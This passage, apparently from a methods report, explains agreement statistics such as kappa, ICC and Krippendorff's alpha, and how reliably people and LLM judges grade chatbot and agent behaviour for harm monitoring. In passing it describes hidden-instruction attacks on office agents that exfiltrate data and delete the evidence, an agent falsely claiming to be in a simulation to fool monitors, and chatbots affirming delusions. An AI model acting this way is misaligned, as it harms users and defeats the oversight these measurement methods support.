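Plain kappa treats a disagreement between mild and severe the same as one between mild and moderate. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which makes it a better choice when two raters use an ordered scale. It uses the same formula as kappa, but with

$$p_o = \sum_{g,h} w_{gh}\, p_{gh}, \qquad p_e = \sum_{g,h} w_{gh}\, p_{g\cdot}\, p_{\cdot h}, \qquad w_{gh} = 1 - \left(\frac{|g-h|}{q-1}\right)^{s}$$

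Here, $p_{gh}$ is the share of cases that the first rater puts in grade $g$ and the second in grade $h$. Overall, the first rater puts a share $p_{g\cdot}$ of cases in grade $g$, and the second puts a share $p_{\cdot h}$ in grade $h$. The number of grades is $q$. The weight $w_{gh}$ is the credit given when the raters choose grades $g$ and $h$, and $s$ determines how quickly the credit falls as the gap between the grades widens.

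The two usual choices are linear weights ($s = 1$) and quadratic weights ($s = 2$). On a four-grade scale, a one-grade gap counts as 0.67 of full agreement with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights, while a two-grade gap counts as 0.33 or 0.56. Readers therefore need to know the weights to interpret a weighted kappa. Huynh-Dagher and colleagues used quadratic weights and got values from 0.23 to 0.43 for their five symptoms.

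The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats grades as numbers with equal steps between them, and it also works for more than two raters. The basic version, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it, is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the true scores between patients and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance from rater differences and other errors. To estimate it from data in which each patient has $k$ ratings, researchers calculate

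$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

$MS_B$ measures how much the patients' average ratings differ from one another, and $MS_W$ measures how much the ratings of the same patient differ.

Because the ICC is a ratio, it can rise either when raters make smaller errors or when patients differ more from one another. Both probably happened with memory impairment in the ten-country trial by Wintner and colleagues. Showing raters the patients' answers raised the ICC from 0.465 to 0.641, but the share of identical grades rose only from 72% to 73%.

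One reason is that gaps of two or more grades fell from 24 patients to 13. The ICC uses squared differences, so a two-grade gap counts four times as much as a one-grade gap. If all these gaps were exactly two grades, the published counts give an error variance of about 0.21 in the control group and 0.17 in the other.

The other reason is that the patients' grades were more spread out, probably because raters who saw the answers noticed more mild problems. The reported ICCs imply that the variance between patients rose from about 0.18 to about 0.31. The smaller errors alone would have raised the ICC only to about 0.51, so most of the gain came from the greater spread.

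*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of ICC and asks researchers to specify which one they used. One important choice is whether to measure consistency or absolute agreement. If one LLM judge always grades one step higher than another, the ICC for consistency is a perfect 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is lower. Absolute agreement is usually the right choice for harm monitors, because a developer who acts on every grade of 3 or above will get very different results from those two judges.

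### Several raters and missing ratings

With more than two raters, some ratings are often missing, because not everyone has time to read every case. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows gaps and suits both categories and ordered grades. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g,h} o_{gh}\,\delta_{gh}^2, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{g,h} N_g N_h\,\delta_{gh}^2$$

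$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same case, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings had nothing to do with the cases. $N$ is the number of ratings that share a case with at least one other rating, and $N_g$ is the number of those in grade $g$. $o_{gh}$ is how often grades $g$ and $h$ occur together in a case. Each pair from a case with $m$ ratings counts as $1/(m-1)$, so that cases with many raters do not dominate.

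The distance between grades $g$ and $h$ is $\delta_{gh}$. For unordered categories, it is 0 if they match and 1 if not. For ordered grades, it is the number of ratings in grades $g$ through $h$, counting only half of the ratings in $g$ and $h$ themselves. An unused grade therefore adds nothing to the distance between its neighbours.

In Krippendorff's example, four observers rate 12 items, and seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. One item has only one rating, which drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. Alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are unordered categories and 0.815 if they are ordered grades. It is higher for ordered grades because on two of the three disputed items, a single observer is one step away from the others.

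Alpha does not solve the problem of rare flags. For the two monitors with 20 flags each, it is 0.49, the same as kappa.

The way ratings go missing also matters. Klein cites evidence that this kind of approach does better than discarding incomplete cases when ratings are missing completely at random, but knew of no studies of other patterns. Reviewers of an AI monitor may read only the transcripts it has already flagged, in which case the missing ratings are far from random. Alpha then measures agreement only on flagged transcripts, and AI developers should be careful not to treat it as agreement on all transcripts.

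### One rater or an average of several

An average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating, because the raters' errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1 + (m-1)R}$$

$R$ is the reliability of one rater's scores, and $R_m$ is the reliability of the average of $m$ raters' scores. If $R$ is 0.50, averaging two raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.67, and averaging four gives 0.80.

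The same data can therefore give very different ICCs. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes recordings that listeners judged, reports an ICC of 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all raters. By the formula, reaching 0.99 takes about 33 raters. The higher figure is correct for the average, but it would be misleading for a system in which one person or one call to an LLM judge decides each case. It is best to report both, as *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* does for three evaluators who scored 132 chatbot answers to dental patients' questions.

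It is not always clear which kind of ICC a study reports. Wintner and colleagues describe theirs as values for the mean of two ratings, but the counts and confidence intervals fit single ratings better. For memory impairment in the control group, the published ICC is 0.465, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.53. With 512 pairs, the expected interval is about the same if the ICC is for single ratings, but about 0.37 to 0.55 if it is for the mean of two. If their description were right, single ratings would be less reliable than the published figures, but the published values probably need no conversion.

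The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. If several LLM judges share a blind spot, averaging their scores will not remove the resulting error. The ICC counts this shared error as a real difference between cases, so the judges will look more reliable than they are.

### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

Reliability means that raters give the same answer, and validity means that the answer is right. If a second physician had seen the 77 women in Turin and also recorded no loss of appetite, the two physicians would have agreed about every patient, even though 27 of the women had reported the problem. Similarly, two monitors that both accept an agent's false claim to be in a simulation will agree that its break-in was harmless.

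Low reliability does limit what a comparison with human labels can show. The first two-by-two table illustrates this if the first "monitor" is a human rater whose labels serve as the reference standard, and the second is a perfect monitor that flags exactly the 20 truly harmful transcripts. The human flagged 10 of these and 10 harmless ones. Scored against the human's labels, the perfect monitor gets a kappa of only 0.49. It appears to miss half of the harmful transcripts, and half of its flags look like false alarms.

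For graded harms, this limit is the square root of the human rating's reliability, assuming that the rating is the true severity plus an independent error. With a reliability of 0.50, even a monitor whose score always equals the true severity can reach a correlation of only about 0.71 with the human rating. Using the average of four such raters as the reference raises the limit to 0.89. For memory impairment in the control group of the ten-country trial, the limit for a single clinician's grades would be about 0.68.

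The reliability of human labels limits how closely a monitor can agree with them only if the monitor's errors are unrelated to the human's. A monitor trained on one rater's labels can learn that rater's mistakes and match the labels almost perfectly. If a monitor agrees with human labels more closely than their reliability should allow, its developer should check whether it has learned the raters' habits rather than how to recognise harm.

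## How consistently people and AI monitors grade model behaviour

Chatbot conversations about suicide, psychosis and other mental health crises are a demanding test for a harm monitor because mistakes can be fatal. But some clinicians have years of training in judging these risks, so if people can agree on how to grade model behaviour in any area, they should probably agree in this one.

### Clinicians and LLM judges on mental health conversations

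Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable or undesirable, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about severe problems such as psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Such conversations are rare in ordinary use, so OpenAI tested on cases it expected to produce bad replies. Agreement on typical cases may be higher.

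These percentages are raw agreement, and how far they exceed chance depends on how many replies the clinicians considered undesirable. If they considered half undesirable, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is between 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered a fifth undesirable, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is between 0.09 and 0.28.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in more detail in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They work for Spring Health, a mental health care company, and were testing VERA-MH, the company's automated safety test for chatbots whose users may be suicidal. Language models played users with ten different profiles in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Six Spring Health clinicians graded the conversations, three to each.

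Each conversation got five grades, for how well the chatbot noticed signs of suicide risk, asked about them, guided the user to human care, supported the user and kept to the limits of an AI. The possible grades were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". The clinicians filled in a 30-item form, and the LLM judge, GPT-4o, received the same items and instructions. As in the CTCAE, the worst item that applied determined each grade.

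Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians, and 0.76 when the researchers added the judge as an extra rater. The judge disagreed with clinicians about as often as they disagreed with each other, in 232 of 1,350 pairs of ratings compared with 229 of 1,350.

The judge underestimated risk in 61 of those 1,350 pairs, choosing one of the two milder grades when a clinician saw high potential for harm. It overestimated risk in 53. Clinicians used the high-harm grade in only 24% of their ratings, so the judge was too mild on about 19% of those high-harm ratings. Bentley and colleagues tried four language models as judges, and the four caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that a majority of clinicians graded as high-harm.

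The clinicians' most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. In the ten-country trial of CTCAE grading, however, most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The worst-item rule probably explains much of this difference, because a single item, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, can move a rating from one end to the other.

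*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, in which a language model plays users with problems such as psychosis, mania or depression, and an LLM judge scores each chatbot reply from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). To check the judge, 27 doctors scored 375 replies on a slider with the same range. They saw one user message and one reply at a time, without the judge's score. Ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

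At least two doctors scored 104 of the replies, and the ICC for a single doctor's score was 0.31. The researchers also subtracted each doctor's average score before calculating correlations, so that a generally harsh doctor would not lower them. The correlation was 0.41 between two doctors and 0.49 between a doctor and the judge.

The judge's lead may be due to chance, since a rough 95% interval for the correlation between doctors runs from 0.24 to 0.56. The sampling may also have contributed to the lead, because Weilnhammer and colleagues picked similar numbers of replies at each of the judge's ten score levels. This probably spread the judge's scores more widely than a random sample would have, and a wider spread tends to raise the judge's correlation with the doctors more than it raises the correlation between doctors.

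Psychiatrists can disagree just as badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to grade 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with a written description of each grade. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the scale. Replies about suicidal thoughts were among the most disputed, with an average deviation of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

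### Why the figures differ so much

The coefficients in this table measure different things, so the order of the rows is not a ranking.

| Study | Cases | Human raters | Scale | Agreement between people | LLM judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Replies in deliberately hard conversations | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77% (raw) | |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 whole conversations | Three of six clinicians per conversation | Four categories on five dimensions | Alpha 0.77 | Alpha 0.76 with the judge as an extra rater |
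| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 375 single replies | 27 doctors, with two or more on 104 replies | Slider from 1 to 10 | ICC 0.31, correlation 0.41 | Correlation 0.49 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 single replies | Three psychiatrists | Five points on eight factors | ICC 0.09–0.30 | |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the rubric probably matters. Raters using the VERA-MH form record whether specific things happened. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study had worked examples but answered one broad question about how safe the reply was. Similarly, agreement in newborn intensive care improved only for events that had their own criteria.

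Detailed descriptions alone don't ensure agreement, though, because the psychiatrists had them and still disagreed. Training may account for some of the difference. The Spring Health clinicians were trained and calibrated before they started, and got feedback after every 30 conversations. They also shared an employer, which Bentley and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated their agreement.

Finer scales expose more disagreement. Two doctors who both find a reply worrying may give it a 6 and a 9 on a slider, but given only two options, they would both call it undesirable. Differences in strictness also lower an ICC for absolute agreement. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average grade of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64.

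The choice of cases affects how hard the task is and how much the cases differ. A whole conversation gives raters more evidence than a single reply. In the SIM-VAIL study, a psychiatrist on the research team also scored 270 whole conversations, and the ICC between the psychiatrist's scores and the AI judge's was 0.73. The comparison with single replies is not clean, because the psychiatrist had helped design the framework and a more capable model judged the whole conversations.

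A high ICC is also hard to reach when replies differ little in quality. One psychiatrist's grades averaged above 4.7 out of 5 on both scales for potential harm, which leaves little room for variation between replies. The low ICCs may therefore exaggerate how much the psychiatrists disagreed on a typical reply.

Newer chatbots may be harder to grade. The alpha between GPT-4o's grades and the clinicians' majority view was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself but 0.71 for conversations with Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed with each other most when grading GPT-4o, and in practice sessions they had been less consistent on chatbots that gave longer, more complicated replies. Each figure is based on only 30 conversations, but developers should probably repeat these checks when they release a new model.

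Pooling different criteria can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two raters answer two yes/no questions about each case. Each says yes to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 10% of the time, at random. Kappa is zero for each question, but pooling the answers gives raw agreement of 82%, chance agreement of 50%, and a kappa of 0.64. The pooled kappa is high only because both raters usually answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

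This could affect the VERA-MH figures, which pool five dimensions. GPT-4o gave the high-harm grade to half of the conversations for failing to ask about risk, but to only about 3% for overstepping the limits of an AI. Jafari and colleagues report a pooled ICC of 0.27, higher than the ICC for six of their eight factors. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each criterion separately, and readers should give the separate figures more weight than the pooled one.

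### Agent transcripts

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, which proposed the L0 to L6 scale for agents, compared LLM judges with a computer program rather than with people. In the tests, an attacker hid instructions in the emails and files of a simulated office. The program graded each episode by fixed rules, such as whether the agent had sent something to the attacker's address. Three LLM judges from different developers graded 188 episodes based on a plain account of the agent's actions.

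Quadratic weighted kappa between each judge and the program ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, and alpha among the three judges was 0.91. But every judge graded all three escalating chains L4, while the program graded them L6. Three chains are only weak evidence of a general blind spot.

This error barely lowers weighted kappa. A judge that made no other mistakes would still score about 0.99, because quadratic weights penalise a two-level gap on a seven-level scale only slightly. Anyone who cares most about the worst incidents should therefore check how accurately a judge grades at the top of the scale, rather than rely on an overall coefficient.

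The judges weren't clearly wrong, either. In the paper's example of an L6 chain, an agent sends data to an outside address and then deletes the sent message. Taken separately, these seem to be an L4 action followed by an L3 action, so a careful human rater might also doubt that the chain counts as escalation.

The mix of cases also made grading fairly easy. The program graded 94 episodes as L0 and 79 as L4, so the judges mostly had to tell harmless episodes apart from ones in which something reached an outsider. When they made mistakes, they tended to grade too high, for example by treating an outside message that was part of the user's task as the attacker's work.

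### Incident reports

People who classify incident reports have only someone else's account of what happened. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to pick out incidents that fit a precisely worded question, as part of a method for tracking trends. The model judged whether each report was about the right kind of subject and whether the harmful event had occurred, answering true, false or indeterminate to each. A full match required "true" for both.

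Human raters did the same for a sample of reports. Three people labelled reports about injuries and damage caused by autonomous vehicles, and four labelled reports about chatbots and self-harm. The table gives the average kappa over pairs of raters.

| Topic | Label | Between people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | Subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Autonomous vehicles | Harmful event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
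| Autonomous vehicles | Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | Subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots | Harmful event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots | Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On both topics, the model agreed with people on full matches more than people agreed with each other. But it did much worse than people at deciding whether an autonomous vehicle had caused injury or damage. One possible reason is that the model had instructions to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. This could lower its agreement on the separate labels without affecting full matches, which treat the two answers as the same.

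Mengesha and colleagues describe the exercise as a sanity check, since it used few raters and a single run of one model. One person's labels for full matches about chatbots were identical to the model's, possibly because that person had seen the model's answers. Without that comparison, average agreement drops from 0.81 to about 0.75.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, had people classify 1,331 reported incidents that affected children. Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the "failure mode", the main thing that went wrong. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes/no flag that marks a plausible worst case when a report can't confirm that the harm fully occurred.

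In one of the incidents, a school's weapon detection system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The researchers classified the harm as a loss of autonomy because the student was not injured. They classified the failure as unreliable software, but the school also had no human check before the armed response. Each incident gets only one failure mode, so two coders could agree on every fact here and still choose different labels. Clinicians have the same problem when they choose between "proctitis" and "rectal hemorrhage" for the same bleeding.

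### Visible facts and inferred states

In the clinical studies, raters tended to agree less about patients' inner states than about things they could see or count, although pain was an exception. Some of the AI studies show a similar pattern.

The clearest example is *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026). Two people without clinical training applied seven yes/no criteria to 64 chatbot replies to simulated users with psychosis. Their overall kappa was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Three LLM judges then applied the same criteria, and their overall kappas against the settled labels were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75.

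The majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the user's delusion. Judging where sympathy for a frightened user turns into support for a delusion is harder than checking whether a reply mentions a doctor. Some cases are still clear, such as when a chatbot recommended a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", to a user who described green shadows that wanted to steal the user's magical powers. The gap may also partly reflect how common each problem was among the 64 replies, since that affects kappa.

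The coding of child-related incidents shows a similar pattern. Agreement was higher on what happened than on why it happened, and lower still on the worst-case flag. But the difference between the first two was only 0.06, too small to mean much in a sample of 150. The agent judges also fit the pattern. They did well on recorded actions, and some of their errors were about whose purpose an action served.

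Other results go against it. The psychiatrists agreed least (ICC 0.09) on how well a reply made the chatbot's limits clear, for instance with a disclaimer, and most (ICC 0.30) on "active listening", which sounds much more subjective. All three could see whether a disclaimer was there, but they disagreed about what a reply needed. One gave high grades only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

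The VERA-MH clinicians disagreed in 34% of conversations on how well the chatbot had guided the user to human care, compared with 25% across all five dimensions. Raters can easily spot a crisis phone number, but to judge whether a reply needs one, they have to infer how much danger the user is in.

In the incident reports, people agreed well about whether a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They agreed much less about whether a report concerned a user in the United States who was seeking support, as the question required. A news report may not mention either detail.

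So a feature's visibility seems to improve agreement mainly when the rubric also defines what counts and the record contains the answer. Reese and colleagues counted any suggestion of professional help as meeting their criterion, whereas the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves how explicit a disclaimer should be. A developer could avoid some of this disagreement by asking raters separately whether the reply contains a disclaimer and whether that disclaimer is enough.

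### What "as good as a human rater" means

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This standard is easy to meet when people agree only moderately, so it helps to know the highest agreement a judge could reach.

The SIM-VAIL figures allow a rough estimate of how closely the judge's scores match the doctors' shared view. If two doctors' scores correlate at 0.41, a judge that matched the shared view perfectly would correlate with one doctor's scores at about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. The real judge reached 0.49, which implies a correlation of about 0.77 with the shared view (0.49 divided by 0.64). That would be better than one doctor and roughly as good as the average of two, but it would still leave about 40% of the variation in the shared view unexplained. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors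 are unrelated to the doctors', and the 0.41 is itself uncertain.

Comparing a judge with a consensus can also be misleading. In the VERA-MH study, the judge's alpha with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, higher than the 0.77 among individual clinicians. But any competent rater should agree better with a majority view than with one person, because the majority view is more reliable. Individual clinicians matched the majority view in about 91% of their ratings, though their own votes counted towards it. A fairer test would leave out one clinician at a time and compare both that clinician and the judge with the remaining clinicians.

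Correlations also don't show whether one grader is stricter than another. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports that LLM judges broadly followed human ratings of mental health replies but gave inflated scores. Such a judge could pass many replies that most people would fail.

An AI judge that makes as many errors as a typical clinician may still make them in a more harmful pattern. When GPT-4o graded the same VERA-MH conversations five times, alpha between the runs was 0.98, so it would probably repeat a mistake about a given kind of conversation almost every time. Six clinicians are more likely to make different mistakes. Overall, GPT-4o was harsher than the majority view in 6.6% of ratings and milder in another 6.6%. But on guidance to human care it was more often harsher (13.3% of ratings) than milder (5.3%), and on whether the chatbot had asked about suicide risk it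 was more often milder (10.5%) than harsher (6.6%). A company that used this judge alone could have an accurate overall score and still consistently overlook chatbots that don't ask about suicide risk.

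## What a monitor is scored against when experts disagree

To find out whether a monitor missed a harmful conversation, a developer has to compare its answer with a label from another source. The labels the developer treats as true are called the reference standard. *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews* (Connolly, Kirwan and Matthews, 2024) reports that even in medicine, researchers dispute whether a single gold standard for measuring harm exists.

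To apply a label such as "serious harm caused by a chatbot", experts must judge whether an event occurred, how severe it was and what caused it. They can agree on one of these and disagree on another. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reviewed trials in which a central committee re-examined what hospital staff had reported. In the ENOS trial, staff recorded serious adverse events in 1,031 patients and the committee in 1,022, though not necessarily in the same patients. In the SOCRATES trial, staff and committee agreed on whether bleeding was major in 88% of cases (kappa 0.74). But the ENOS raters agreed only 54% of the time on whether the treatment had caused an event (weighted kappa 0.31).

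Each question therefore needs its own reference standard.

| Question | Example | Possible reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Did it occur? | Did the chatbot encourage self-harm? | Several people read the full transcript and apply a written definition |
| How severe was it? | How dangerous was the reply? | Several trained raters grade it, and the user gives a separate account |
| What caused it? | Would the user have come to harm anyway? | A comparison with similar users who had a different chatbot or none |

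### A single expert

One expert's labels are the cheapest reference standard, but they can greatly inflate the count of a rare event. The best-known example is *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001), in which Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had physicians review the records of 111 patients who died in seven US veterans' hospitals. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* summarises the results. By the physicians' ratings, optimal care might have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and 6% were probably or definitely preventable. But in almost every case where one physician blamed an error, most of that death's reviewers disagreed. After a closer analysis, Hayward and Hofer estimated that optimal care would have given only 0.5% of the patients at least three more months in good health.

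The fall from 6% to 0.5% partly reflects the new requirement of three months in good health. But *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the same deaths without that requirement and still got a rate below 1% after removing the effects of inconsistent reviewers. A single review had a reliability of only 0.23 for those deaths and 0.27 for 191 deaths in England and Wales. At a reliability of about 0.25, reaching 0.80 requires averaging 12 independent reviews.

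When an event is rare, errors inflate its count because there are few true cases to miss and many other cases to flag wrongly. Suppose better care could have prevented 10 of 1,000 deaths. A reviewer who recognises 8 of the 10 and wrongly judges 5% of the other 990 to be preventable will report about 58 preventable deaths, nearly six times the true number.

Lucian Leape disputed the lower estimate. He had co-authored the report whose much higher national death toll Hayward and Hofer were questioning, and he told reporters that their sample was too small and that they had got their result by "statistical torturing". A commentary published by APSF (2001), a foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, argued that many of the reviewers probably wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad. It also pointed out that the study's unadjusted 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier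 large study. But that similarity is weak evidence for either figure, because two studies that rely on similarly unreliable reviews can overcount by a similar amount.

### Majority votes and tie-breakers

More reviewers help, but a majority vote of three doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example above, three such reviewers making independent errors would report about 16 preventable deaths by majority vote, still 60% too many. In simulations, Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) similarly found that a majority vote of three can overestimate preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with a reliable measure such as 50 reviewers per case.

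The number of cases that count as harmful can also depend heavily on the voting rule. In *Preventable deaths* (Dubois and Brook, 1988), at least three physicians judged summaries of 182 hospital deaths. The share of preventable deaths was 27% if two of three had to agree and 14% if all three did. A developer who reports how often a monitor agrees with "expert consensus" should therefore state the voting rule used to define consensus.

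Studies often use two reviewers and call in a third only when the two disagree. Fairchild and colleagues did this for their 100 radiotherapy notes. The consensus labels matched one reviewer's with a kappa of 0.95 and the other's with a kappa of 0.75. So the third physician usually sided with the same reviewer, and the consensus was close to that reviewer's own labels.

This may have been the right outcome. The published counts suggest that when only one reviewer marked a symptom as present, the third physician accepted it about four times out of five, including all nine disputed mentions of bladder inflammation. The reviewers seem more likely to have differed in how thoroughly they read the notes than in their opinions. But the third physician could have shared one reviewer's habits, which would produce the same numbers, and a fourth physician might have sided with the other reviewer.

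Either way, a monitor that reads notes like the first reviewer will score much better than one that reads them like the second. Developers should report how closely each rater matches the consensus, so that others can see whether one person's labels dominate. They should also have the tie-breaker read some cases on which the first two agreed. Otherwise, an event that both of them overlooked will be missing from the reference standard, and a monitor that finds it will be marked as raising a false alarm.

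A similar problem arises when experts check only the cases that a system has flagged. Connolly and colleagues reviewed 56 studies that checked hospitals' coded records of adverse events against patients' charts, and 24 of those studies looked only at flagged charts. Such studies can show how many flags are correct but not how many harms the system missed.

Reviewers also commonly reach a consensus through discussion, but a 2000 study by Hofer and colleagues found that discussion did not make reviews of hospital quality more reliable. Two reviewers who discuss a case may well end up agreeing with each other, but a different pair could settle on a different answer.

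### Endpoint committees

Large trials often send possible events to an endpoint committee, a panel of experts who judge whether each event meets the trial's definition without knowing which treatment the patient received. This is about as careful as expert labelling gets, but it is expensive. In nine stroke trials, it cost an average of about £2,300 per corrected outcome.

Committees rarely change a trial's conclusion. Godolphin and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that re-analysed 47 trials using hospital staff's original reports instead of the committees' decisions. On average, the estimated treatment effects were the same (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). The ratio for 14 trials that aimed to prevent strokes or related events was 1.02.

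The committees do reject many individual events. In *Impact of Outcome Adjudication in Kidney Disease Trials*, the committee of one large trial rejected 25% of the reported heart attacks, strokes and similar events. It also searched 3,538 other reports and found 194 events that hospitals had not put in this category. The treatment still appeared to reduce the rate of these events by about the same amount, 20% before the committee's review and 17% after it.

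The conclusions survive because a trial compares two groups, and mistakes that are equally common in both mostly cancel out. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, show that the estimated difference in event rates is

$$\hat\beta = \beta\,(1 - \varphi - \theta)$$

where $\beta$ is the true difference, $\varphi$ is the share of non-events that raters wrongly count as events, and $\theta$ is the share of events that they miss. If both error rates are 5%, a true difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 18.

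Rating errors don't cancel out if raters make different mistakes in the two groups. In one simulated stroke trial described by Godolphin and colleagues, raters had to misclassify about 65% of events at random before the result changed. When the errors favoured one treatment, misclassifying about 2% to 6% of patients was enough to change it.

The evidence on committees is reassuring for some uses of an AI harm monitor but not for others. A developer comparing two models with the same monitor can tolerate many errors if they are equally common for both, because they cancel out in the comparison. But an LLM judge may be more lenient towards one model's writing style, just as a physician who knows which drug a patient received may be more lenient towards that drug. The errors also don't cancel out when a developer reports the rate of harm for a single model.

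A committee's decisions may also be less accurate than they look. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) covers seven trials with 46,691 patients. Committees confirmed between 62% and 88% of the hospital stays that local physicians had attributed to heart failure. But patients were about as likely to die after a rejected event as after a confirmed one. In the largest of the heart failure trials, there were 16.6 deaths per 100 patient-years after rejected events, 17.1 after confirmed ones and 6.4 among patients without such a hospital stay.

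This doesn't prove that the rejected events were heart failure, since patients with heart failure who are hospitalized for any reason are more likely to die. But in one of the trials, PARAGON-HF, nearly 92% of the rejections were due to missing paperwork. The choice of standard affected that trial's main result, which was borderline with the committee's decisions but nominally positive with the local physicians' reports. It was also positive when experts re-reviewed the events and judged how probable heart failure was.

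People who label AI transcripts face the same problem when a record is incomplete. If "not harmful" also covers "the transcript doesn't show whether anyone was harmed", a monitor scored against those labels will be marked wrong for flags that may be correct. A separate label for insufficient evidence would avoid this.

A committee can also introduce bias. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, argue that this happened in a trial of the heart drug ticagrelor. The committee and the hospitals disagreed about 211 of the 1,878 events in the main result. The committee's version favoured ticagrelor in 139 of these and the older drug in 72. The paper calls for caution, because two of its confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates, and it puts the odds of such a split arising by chance at one in 485 trillion, when a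 standard calculation gives roughly one in 200,000. The split is still too uneven to be luck, but it doesn't show whether the committee was biased or the hospitals had made more mistakes in one group.

### The affected person's own report

A patient's report and a clinician's grade measure different things, so asking the patient may not settle a disagreement between clinicians. A CTCAE grade combines symptoms with the treatment they call for, while a patient questionnaire records how often a symptom occurs, how bad it feels or how much it interferes with life. A patient can be miserable with diarrhea that a clinician correctly grades as mild because there are only three extra stools a day.

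*Clinician-reported symptomatic adverse events in cancer trials* compared clinicians' and patients' reports in 207 randomised trials. For each trial, the researchers determined whether each set of reports favoured the new treatment, the control treatment or neither. The two sets agreed in 35.8% of trials. The published counts imply that about 33% would agree by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.05.

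In half of the trials, patients' reports were more favourable to the new treatment than clinicians' reports, and the reverse happened in only 14%, so clinicians were not simply overlooking problems with the new treatments. Part of the mismatch arises because the patients' questionnaires also covered general wellbeing and daily functioning, which a new drug can improve by shrinking a tumour even if it causes more nausea.

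Users can report distress that a transcript doesn't show, so their accounts belong in the evidence on severity. But they may not recognise some harms at the time. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Someone whose delusion a chatbot has just confirmed may be very satisfied with the answer. If a developer used approval as the reference standard, correctly flagging this conversation would count as a false positive.

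### Estimating the truth and the raters' errors together

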